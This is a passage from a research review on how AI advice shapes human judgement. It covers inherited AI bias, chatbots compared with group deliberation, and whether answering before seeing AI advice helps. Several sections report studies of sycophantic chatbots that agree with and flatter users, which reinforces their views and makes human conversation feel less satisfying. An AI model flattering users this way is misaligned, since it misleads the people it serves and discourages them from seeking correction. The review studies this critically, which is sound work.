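The same point weakens the comparison between the two original chains. The network's bias was about 15 points and the human answers' about five. People absorbed roughly 42% of the network's bias (6.4 of 15.3 points). If they had absorbed the same share from other people, their rate would have risen by about two points, which is within the experiment's margin of error (−1 to +3). The human chain therefore can't show that people resist bias from other people. In the group that saw the network's answers labelled as human, the rate rose from 50.5% to 55.3%, which suggests that they don't.

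The "other participant" was also a composite of 50 people, each of whom supplied six of the 300 human answers. It was probably less consistent than a real individual would have been, which would make any bias harder to learn. Participants saw only one-word answers and couldn't ask for reasons or argue, as they could with a colleague.

The effect of labelling a source as AI may partly come from the wording. Participants were told that the AI "was trained to perform the task", but that the other person had only done it before. The network was actually right about 66% of the time, slightly more than the 63% for the people it learned from.

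In other studies, an AI label didn't reliably make people more receptive. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found that people updated similarly under both labels, as noted earlier. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer over advice labelled as AI, and in one of two experiments they agreed with it less on difficult cases. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that telling people that statements might come from AI made no significant overall difference to their responses. Greater trust in AI doesn't always change behaviour either. In a donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations were no different.

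### Drifting despite answering first

People gave their first answer to each array before seeing the network's, so the network's answer to that array can't have anchored theirs. They must have learned something general from earlier arrays. Someone who keeps answering "more happy" to borderline faces and then seeing the network answer "more sad" may start to call such faces sad. Likewise, if a manager scores every supplier before checking the AI's score, her scores could still move towards the AI's over several months. Answering first might still help within a single decision, but it didn't prevent this slower influence in the experiment.

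Glickman and Sharot examined the learning more closely with 120 people who watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 trials alone, each person did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms, in varying order:

- The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage.
- The biased algorithm gave answers that were too high, by 25 points on average.
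- The noisy algorithm was wrong by about as much as the biased one, but in both directions.

People made their own estimate and then decided how much weight the algorithm should get in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only after choosing the weight, so they had to base that choice on their overall impression of the algorithm. The table shows the effect on the estimates they made alone, in percentage points.

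| Algorithm | Average bias of people's estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 14.4 |

Only the biased algorithm reliably increased people's bias, even though the noisy one made errors of about the same size. It seems that people learn from errors that consistently point the same way, while random errors cancel out. The effect was small, about two points out of a possible 25. But when 50 people in a follow-up worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, their bias averaged 5.0 points and grew by about a point per block.

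The accurate algorithm made people more accurate, and a similar follow-up found that this benefit also grew with practice. People can therefore pick up an AI's skill in the same way as its bias. The biased algorithm changed the direction of people's errors but did not reliably increase their average size. A change in direction would matter most where many small errors add up, such as when a company consistently overestimates one type of supplier.

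People weren't good at noticing this influence. On a seven-point scale, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence on them about one point higher than the biased one's. Glickman and Sharot argue that the two had been equally influential, but this is hard to establish because it requires comparing an increase in bias with a reduction in error. One of their two methods also divides by people's original bias, which was close to zero on average, so its results are very imprecise. There is clearer evidence that people misjudged the biased algorithm's influence relative to the noisy one's. They rated the two about equally, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates in one direction.

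### Pictures of financial managers

A third experiment used output from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44% of such jobs.

On each of 100 trials, participants saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the 100 participants then looked at the AI's images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the rest looked at abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the task, the share of choices going to White men rose from 32% to 38% in the group that saw the AI's images and fell from 28% to 27% in the other group. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable, and the researchers found the effect again in a follow-up with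 a slightly different task.

This result is closer to everyday life than judgements about dots, but it doesn't show that AI images bias people more than other images do. Photographs chosen by a human editor might have had the same effect. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* cites an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues (2023) in which googling images of occupations amplified gender bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences. Participants in the AI image study may also have guessed what it was about, since they were given the same choices immediately before and after seeing pictures of managers.

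### When the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had found that people who used a biased AI for a simulated medical task kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same kind of task to test whether warnings help.

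In the first of three preregistered experiments, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommendation appeared with each of the first 60 samples. The recommendation was wrong for every sample that was 40% dark and 60% light, and correct for all the others. The students then classified 25 samples without the AI.

Students who weren't told how accurate the AI was got 29% of the 40/60 samples wrong while using it and 19% wrong afterwards. On samples with the opposite proportions, where the AI had been right, they got 5% and 3% wrong. Much of the bias therefore remained after the advice stopped, even though the students could see the cells and knew the rule.

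Students told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong did better, with error rates of 13% and then 7%, and they were no worse on the other samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct did not differ reliably from those told that 20% were wrong.

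A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped in the second experiment, with 198 people. It reduced errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17% while people used the AI, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. As noted earlier, warnings didn't stop biased autocomplete suggestions from shifting people's attitudes. Warnings may work better when people can check the AI's advice against something they can see, as they could with the cells.

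Sessions in the later experiments lasted only about 14 minutes, so nobody knows whether the bias would have persisted until the next day. Some effects fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 American adults, talking to a chatbot shifted the values people prioritised towards more personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. However, that study involved a single conversation rather than dozens of corrections in the same direction.

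### Later work with language models

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the face experiment, including its matching human chain. Later experiments have tested whether language models can spread bias, but most did not compare the models with people.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 782 people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers. Even without advice, people tended to choose stereotypically masculine traits for men and feminine ones for women. Recommendations that followed these stereotypes increased the tendency, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. The researchers scripted the "AI" recommendations in the first two experiments. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote character descriptions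 based on traits the researchers had chosen, and the results were similar.

Allan and colleagues also report that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. In the second experiment, for example, people's choices showed 46% of the bias in stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in counter-stereotypical ones. This measure uses people's final bias rather than how much it changed, so the stereotypes they already held raise the first figure and lower the second. The gap could appear even if both kinds of recommendations shifted people equally.

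The recommendations stayed on screen while people chose, so these experiments measured immediate influence, not what people carried over into later judgements. The same seems to be true of a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Its 528 participants screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races, and the participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without AI advice, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

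Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce and doesn't clearly show people absorbing AI bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the typical errors of language models with those of human forecasters across different kinds of question. The correlation between the two fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 afterward, whereas it should have risen if forecasters were absorbing the models' biases. The samples were small and the mix of questions may have changed, so the fall is only weak evidence that forecasters were resisting AI influence. The high correlation before the release is more informative, because it suggests that the models had learned biases that people already had. The paper argues that a person who shares such a bias may take the AI's agreement as confirmation and miss a chance to correct the bias.

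## How does talking to a chatbot compare with discussing a decision with people?

No study has yet shown that talking to a chatbot reinforces people's assumptions more than talking to other people does. Two studies seem to favour talking to people, but their human discussions also differed from the chats in several other ways. The experiment that came closest to a like-for-like comparison found no reliable difference. The comparison also depends heavily on which people are involved, because some groups are bad at correcting their members.

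### What discussion does to a group

When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to come out leaning further. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and it can happen without flattery. Suppose the manager and three colleagues all favour the reliable supplier, and each has three reasons of their own for it and one against. In a frank discussion, each could hear nine new reasons in favour and only three against. People may also want to seem at least as committed as the rest of the group.

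Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* that Americans mostly talk politics with members of their own party who share their views. So for many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot that agrees with them is a friend who does too.

Groups also dwell on what everyone already knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) demonstrated this with what is now called a hidden profile, in which the best option looks worse to each member than it would if they combined their information. Groups picked the best candidate for a post 83% of the time when every member had all the information about the candidates, but did far worse when each member had only part of it. Stasser and Titus argue that members mostly discuss what they all knew beforehand and what supports their existing preferences.

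A small example shows how this can happen even if nobody holds anything back on purpose. Suppose the reliable supplier has four advantages and the cheap one has three. Each of three colleagues knows all three advantages of the cheap supplier but only two of the reliable one's, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else does. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that a fact comes up is:

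- known to one person: 30%
- known to all three: 1 − 0.7³ = 66%

On average, the group will hear about 2.0 advantages of the cheap supplier and 1.6 of the reliable one, so the discussion will favour the wrong supplier.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues ran a large modern version in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025). Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The 30 facts together clearly favoured Eldoron, but each member saw only some of them, and those favoured Myloria. Only 31% of groups working without help chose Eldoron.

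The failure to share information was only part of the problem. If these groups had counted the good and bad points that members did mention, 60% of them would have chosen Eldoron. Across all the groups in the study, choices were also more closely related to the facts about Myloria, the early favourite, than to the facts about Eldoron. A shared first impression can therefore survive a discussion that brings up enough evidence against it. Groups of language models have trouble with such tasks too, according to *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), so having chatbots confer with each other is not an obvious remedy.

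Someone who consults one chatbot instead of a group avoids the problem of people repeating what they all already know, but also loses the knowledge that only some of them have. For example, a colleague may know that a reliable supplier is about to lose its best engineer, and a chatbot can't supply that fact unless someone has made it available to the chatbot.

### When groups do better

Groups can do better when their members disagree and someone organises the discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s with this in mind. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites evidence that participants learn from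 the process and that it can bring opponents closer together on complex policy questions.

An AI can help organise a group discussion, although the evidence is mixed. In the city experiment, GPT-4o facilitated some of the groups. It knew none of the facts, but it prompted quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator. Even so, only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, and Alsobay and colleagues found no reliable difference in choices between groups with the AI, a human facilitator or no facilitator.

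Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success in a hiring task with 138 groups of three. Their facilitator, GPT-5, also wasn't given the answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling on a candidate too soon. All three members chose the best candidate in 57% of groups with the AI and 33% without it. Some of this gain may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgement, because only unanimous groups could count as correct and the AI made unanimity much more likely.

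The two tasks also started differently. Everyone in the city experiment leaned towards the same wrong answer, while the members of each hiring group began with information that pointed to different candidates. An AI that gets people talking may help more when they don't already agree, but nobody has tested this by varying people's starting opinions while keeping the same facilitator.

AI can also join the discussion as a participant. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran online discussions among 221 students over four days, some with AI participants and some without. The share of students who got no reply fell from 63% without AI to 21–27% with it, depending on the type of AI. The students' own contributions also became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. The study had only nine discussion threads, so one or two unusual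 threads could have affected the result.

In simulated discussions based on the forum Reddit, comments by ordinary AI agents were more alike than the real human comments, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.23. If both findings hold up, an AI may broaden a discussion when it joins people but narrow it when it replaces them.

### The executives' forecasts

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in the Harvard Business Review, describes a widely reported experiment that compared ChatGPT with human colleagues. According to Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), about 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia, which had been rising, and privately forecast the price a month later. They were then randomly assigned either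 to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Finally, they gave a revised forecast.

| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Forecasts given with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy, compared with first forecasts | Worse | Better |

The two groups started with similar expectations and ended about $7 apart, so whom people consulted clearly mattered. The accuracy result is much weaker because all 300 people forecast the same stock's price for the same month. If most of the first forecasts were too high, raising them for any reason made them less accurate and lowering them helped. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the same conversations could have made the ChatGPT users look like the better forecasters.

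Discussion in a group also has a statistical advantage. Suppose four managers' forecasts are each typically off by $20, for unrelated reasons. The average of the four will typically be off by only $10 (20 / √4), so the managers would improve just by averaging their forecasts. This can't explain why the peer groups became less optimistic, because averaging within groups doesn't change the overall average. One explanation in Çelebi's report is that people toned down extreme views to avoid looking naive in front of their peers.

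ChatGPT may have been a poor adviser for this task. The version in the experiment had no live market data. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) find in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models rely too much on past trends when they forecast share returns. The models' forecasts are also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals are too narrow. A human adviser with the same biases might have raised the managers' forecasts just as much.

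The evidence on confidence is also indirect. Parra-Moyano and colleagues treated a forecast with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. But someone who copies a figure such as $131.50 from a chatbot may be no surer of it than someone who says "about 130".

No group reconsidered its forecasts without consulting anyone, so some of the revisions might have happened anyway. It's also unclear whether ChatGPT reinforced what the managers already believed, because the average could have risen by $5.11 if it made the optimists more optimistic or the pessimists less pessimistic. Only the first would be polarisation. Making a private forecast first didn't stop ChatGPT from changing the managers' forecasts, though it may have limited how much they changed.

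### Chats compared with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues compared chats with human deliberation on a much larger scale. They asked 4,088 Americans about some of 65 policy proposals, on topics such as taxes, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss their topic with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to chat with a model about travel. Everyone then answered the policy questions again. The researchers compared the changes in answers with those in four deliberative polls held on the same proposals between 2019 and 2023.

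Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after chats as they had after deliberation. The travel chats produced no such match, so the match seems to come from discussing the topic rather than from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

People's opinions varied more after the chats. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 after chats about American politics and by 0.10 after chats about AI policy, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 after deliberation. The rise was statistically reliable when Hewitt and colleagues compared opinions before and after the chats, but not when they compared it with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may therefore come from asking people the same questions twice.

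A wider spread also isn't necessarily polarisation. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 3, and each chat moves a person up or down by a random amount that has nothing to do with their original view. If those random movements have a standard deviation of 0.8, the new spread is:

√(3² + 0.8²) = 3.10

The spread has risen by 0.10, about as much as in the study, although no chat systematically pushed people towards their own side. Random movement would also make the study's result easier to reconcile with the moderation that Conlon and Schwardmann found, because it wouldn't widen the gap they measured between people who leaned in opposite directions.

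The gap between the parties is more informative. After the deliberative polls, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 0.31 points closer. After the chats they were 0.03 points further apart, a change that could easily be chance. So the chats didn't bring the parties together as deliberation had. Hewitt and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. They suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than a political opponent would be, but they didn't test this.

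Several others are possible, because the deliberative polls differed from the chats in much more than the partner:

| | Chat | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | One AI model | A small group with differing views |
| Time | About ten minutes | Far longer |
| Preparation | None provided | Balanced briefing materials |
| Experts | None | Competing experts who answered questions |
| Participants | Recruited online | Random samples of the public |
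| Year | 2025 or later | 2019 to 2023 |

Any of these could have affected the partisan gap. An hour of reading balanced materials might have reduced it even if participants had never met. The study shows that a short chat with a chatbot doesn't do everything a carefully organised deliberation does, which is also true of most conversations people have about politics.

### The same conversation with a person or a chatbot

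In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) report an experiment that holds more constant. They asked 200 people in Israel five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Each person then either discussed the questions with a partner on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs giving a partner's views. Participants were randomly assigned a human or GPT-4 as their partner and knew which it was. The whole experiment was in Hebrew.

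| | Answers changed with a human partner | Answers changed with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Live discussion | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Written paragraphs | 21.2% | 18.4% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and a further analysis suggested that human and AI partners had similar effects. But the experiment had only 50 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest difference. People became more confident after live discussions with either a human or an AI.

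However, Havin and Kleinman gave GPT-4 a name, an occupation and randomly chosen opinions, and told it to be assertive, so it wasn't acting as an ordinary assistant. Like a human stranger, it would often disagree with the participant, and disagreement often led people to change their answers. The result suggests that people respond to a chatbot with its own opinions much as they respond to a person, but it doesn't show what happens when the chatbot tends to agree with them, as ordinary chatbots do. Because participants could only answer yes or no, the researchers also couldn't tell whether someone who kept the same answer had become more extreme.

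Researchers can also use opinionated chatbots to separate the effects of party affiliation and disagreement. These are hard to tell apart in human conversation, because a political opponent normally belongs to the other party and disagrees with you. Kim and colleagues had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they cared about.

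Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the opposing party reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by about 5 points. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by about 3, from a starting average of 47.5. But people's own positions on the issue didn't reliably change, and at least a month later most of the effects had disappeared. A fall in hostility after a conversation therefore doesn't show that people have reconsidered their assumptions.

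### Does an agreeable AI make human conversation less appealing?

People who consult a chatbot can also ask their friends, who may correct what it got wrong. This is less likely to happen if talking to an agreeable AI makes people less inclined to discuss the matter further. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, so their results don't depend on comparing an AI that agrees with one that disagrees.

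In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). A random person from this group would expect more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Users of the sycophantic AI were also more likely to feel that they had talked the situation through enough (0.26 standard deviations). This second finding matters more for decisions, because someone who feels finished with a question may never hear a colleague's objection.

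In another study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of these AIs, a third AI that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users didn't spend less time with other people or feel reliably less understood by them, but the AI made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

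The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had labelled that measure exploratory in advance. The comparison alone also can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Still, the study lasted three weeks, far longer than the single conversations in most of this research.

In another experiment, with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who used a neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's perspective. This makes it more likely that much of the gap Cheng, Lee and colleagues found between agreeing and disagreeing AIs came from the AI's disagreement. The two studies used different measures, though, so agreement could still make people feel more justified without making them blame anyone else more.

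### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether a chatbot reinforces assumptions more than people do, researchers would have to give the chatbot and the human partners the same information. Otherwise, a colleague with more information than the chatbot will look like a better influence for that reason alone. Researchers should also keep the conversations equally long and have a third group spend the same time thinking alone.

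The range of views matters just as much. Comparing one chatbot with five colleagues who disagree mixes up the effect of AI with the effect of hearing several opinions. A single colleague would be a fairer match for an ordinary chatbot. Researchers could compare a group with differing views to several chatbots that argue for different positions, which Kim and colleagues' method makes practical.

The human and AI partners should also be about equally accurate. Researchers could record what each partner would have answered alone, then compare cases in which the two were about equally far from the truth. They would need many questions, with participants' first estimates too low on some and too high on others, so that a general push towards optimism couldn't be mistaken for good or bad judgement. They should report results separately for people who started too low and people who started too high.

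Studies comparing the two might also have to record which partner people wanted. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they preferred to talk to a person or a chatbot, and the researchers assigned some of them to the one they hadn't picked. Both kinds of listener had the same instructions. The AI had an advantage only when people had chosen it. The study was about comfort rather than decisions, but preferring one partner could also affect how seriously people take that partner's arguments.

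An experiment with all these controls would isolate the effect of talking to an AI. But the manager couldn't use it to decide whom to ask, because the controls would remove the differences that make some colleagues worth asking and others not. To help with that decision, researchers would have to let people consult the colleagues they normally turn to, including those who already agree with them, and compare the results with those from an ordinary chatbot.

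## Does it help to record one's own view before seeing the AI's?

People who record their own view first tend to follow the AI less, but they don't reliably make better decisions. They avoid some of the AI's mistakes but reject some of its correct advice. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how often the AI is right.

Researchers therefore need to measure under-reliance as well as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts overreliance with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI advice. Anything that only makes people more stubborn will reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance, and it will look like a success if researchers check only the cases where the AI was wrong.

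Many experiments on AI advice can't show whether recording one's own view first helps, because they use the judge-advisor design, in which every participant answers before seeing the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* describes this design as widely adopted in the field. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers also need a group that sees the AI's answer straight away.

### Radiologists who went first

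The 2022 X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues involved 19 radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight recorded their own view before seeing it.

Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each, for a total of 1,320 yes-or-no judgements per person. Between 10 and 13 experts had already labelled each image, and the researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of them had identified it. The researchers deliberately chose images on which the experts had disagreed. Only 7% of the possible findings were present.

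The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red flag next to any finding that scored 0.6 or more. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, while those who recorded their own view first marked 65%.

Comparing findings just above and just below the flag threshold of 0.6 gives a sharper test of whether flags influence radiologists. A finding that scores 0.61 is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 0.59, but only the higher-scoring finding gets a flag. If flags had no influence, the share of findings that radiologists marked as present would rise smoothly across the threshold. Instead, it jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's view at once and by 11 points among those who recorded their own view first. In the raw figures, the radiologists who saw the AI's view at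 once marked 20% of findings as present just below the threshold and 48% just above it. Those who recorded their own view first marked 25% and 40%.

The AI's influence may not explain all of the 11-point jump. The eight radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the AI's output, out of roughly 1,160 flagged judgements. A fitted line can also show a jump where the real relationship is steep but has no jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of anchoring than the jump in one group.

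| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Jump at the flag threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which experts tend to agree, so that the labels are most reliable.

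Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's clearly reduced the AI's influence but did not make the diagnoses more accurate overall. It helped only when the AI was wrong, which wasn't often. Measured against the same labels, the AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group.

With so few participants, most of these differences are uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues set their significance level at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and they estimated before the analysis that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. The gap between 71% and 65% is significant at their level (p = 0.07) but not at the usual one. The 66% accuracy figure has a standard error of four points, as large as the difference it is used to show. They had also already seen other results when they decided to look separately at findings with reliable labels. The difference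 in the jump at the threshold is the best-supported result (p < 0.01).

More encouragingly, another of these later analyses found that almost all the extra agreement came from findings that don't need immediate care. Radiologists who saw the AI's view at once marked 76% of the flagged non-critical findings as present, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own view first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the diagnoses that matter most and so relied less on the flags.

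### The cost of having an answer already

The radiologists who recorded their own view first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. Even if every change had been an improvement, their accuracy would have risen by less than a percentage point.

The radiologists who went first would have done better to defer to the AI more often. They ended up disagreeing with it on about 11% of findings, and it was four percentage points more accurate than they were. Because exactly one side is right when two yes-or-no answers differ, these disagreements must have consisted of about 7.5% of all findings where the AI was right and 3.5% where the radiologists were. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

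Radiologists who recorded their own view first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they marked a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged. They wanted one 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen the AI from the start. They also felt more strongly that the AI slowed them down, although both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

The 5% figure counts only complete reversals. A radiologist whose confidence in a finding fell from 90% to 60% would still mark it as present. People may use advice more when they can move partway towards it, and recording a view first doesn't always make them stick to it. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, everyone made a forecast first and still gave the AI's recommendations more than half the weight, by the main estimate. A different calculation, which averages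 over participants, puts the weight at 0.41 for one of the two AI tools.

### Is it the recording that makes people stubborn?

People usually adjust their estimates too little towards human advice as well. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) note in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that it makes the estimates less accurate.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether people use advice better if they have no view of their own. In the first of three experiments, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half of them gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The rest were never told what the food was. They saw a question about a letter, such as "D", and six estimates by people who knew which food it stood for.

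The students who didn't know what food they were judging had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who knew. Advice had helped the students who knew the food, whose error on their first estimates was 91. But they kept their own estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases, and with six opinions in front of them they were about as accurate as the average of two random opinions. Averaging all six would have reduced their error to 55.

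Writing down a first estimate doesn't seem to explain the gap between students who knew the food and students who didn't. The gap was the same (76 against 66) in the second experiment, where nobody recorded a first estimate. In the third experiment, knowing the food did much less damage if students learned it after the advice. Students who made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise, had a final error of 66, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the beginning.

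Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for other people's. They doubt that the cause is commitment to a first answer, because the questions were neutral and the students answered privately and were paid for accuracy. If they are right, a manager who has read both offers and privately formed a view will discount the chatbot's answer whether or not she writes her view down. People should also discount the chatbot's answer less when it gives reasons than when it gives only a number or a red flag. That isn't always better, since they may find its reasons convincing even when it is wrong.

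These results don't transfer easily to the AI-first order, though they seem to favour it. Each student's own estimate was one of six that were about equally good, so the student should have given it only about a sixth of the weight. The manager may know far more about her suppliers than the chatbot does, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgement matters less for someone with more expertise than her advisers. The students also saw several independent opinions, whose errors partly cancelled out. A chatbot usually gives one answer, without showing how widely other opinions vary.

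Rader and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when people received a single piece of advice. In one experiment, 1,232 people guessed ages from photographs, and some of the advice was badly off, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, people who guessed before getting advice were more accurate overall. Guessing first involved no trade-off, because people who saw the advice first moved too far from good advice and stayed too close to bad advice. Both orders produced more accurate guesses than no advice.

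Whether people push away from advice may depend on who they think is giving it. In one of the experiments, participants were told that the advice was another survey taker's answer, when it was actually the median of many guesses. They had good reason to doubt a single stranger's answer. The radiologists knew their advice came from a diagnostic tool, and those who saw it first agreed with it more.

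### Earlier tests with algorithms

Two older experiments are often cited in favour of going first. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial if released, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants gave a probability for each of 40 cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw an algorithm's prediction in one of five ways. The score for each answer was:

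score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so predicting a 30% risk for someone who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

In both settings, people predicted best when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and then predicted again. Fogliato and colleagues call the improvement marginal. These participants also thought about each case twice, which might have helped even without an algorithm. No version of the task led people to rely on the algorithm more when it was doing well. The algorithm's predictions were only moderately good. Given one defendant who would break the terms of release and one who wouldn't, it rated the first as riskier about 66% of the time.

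In a similar experiment from 2021, Fogliato and two colleagues found no anchoring and no difference in performance between the orders.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of what they call "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, automatic decisions. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases, suggested replacements with short explanations. One forcing design made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately.

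| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. People with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI, and forcing made no reliable difference to accuracy across all the meals. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice was visible at once and about 67% of the time with forcing, so forcing reduced the benefit of good advice.

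Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three forcing designs and reported their results together, so the 27% figure doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. A 30-second wait may help as much as recording an answer, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

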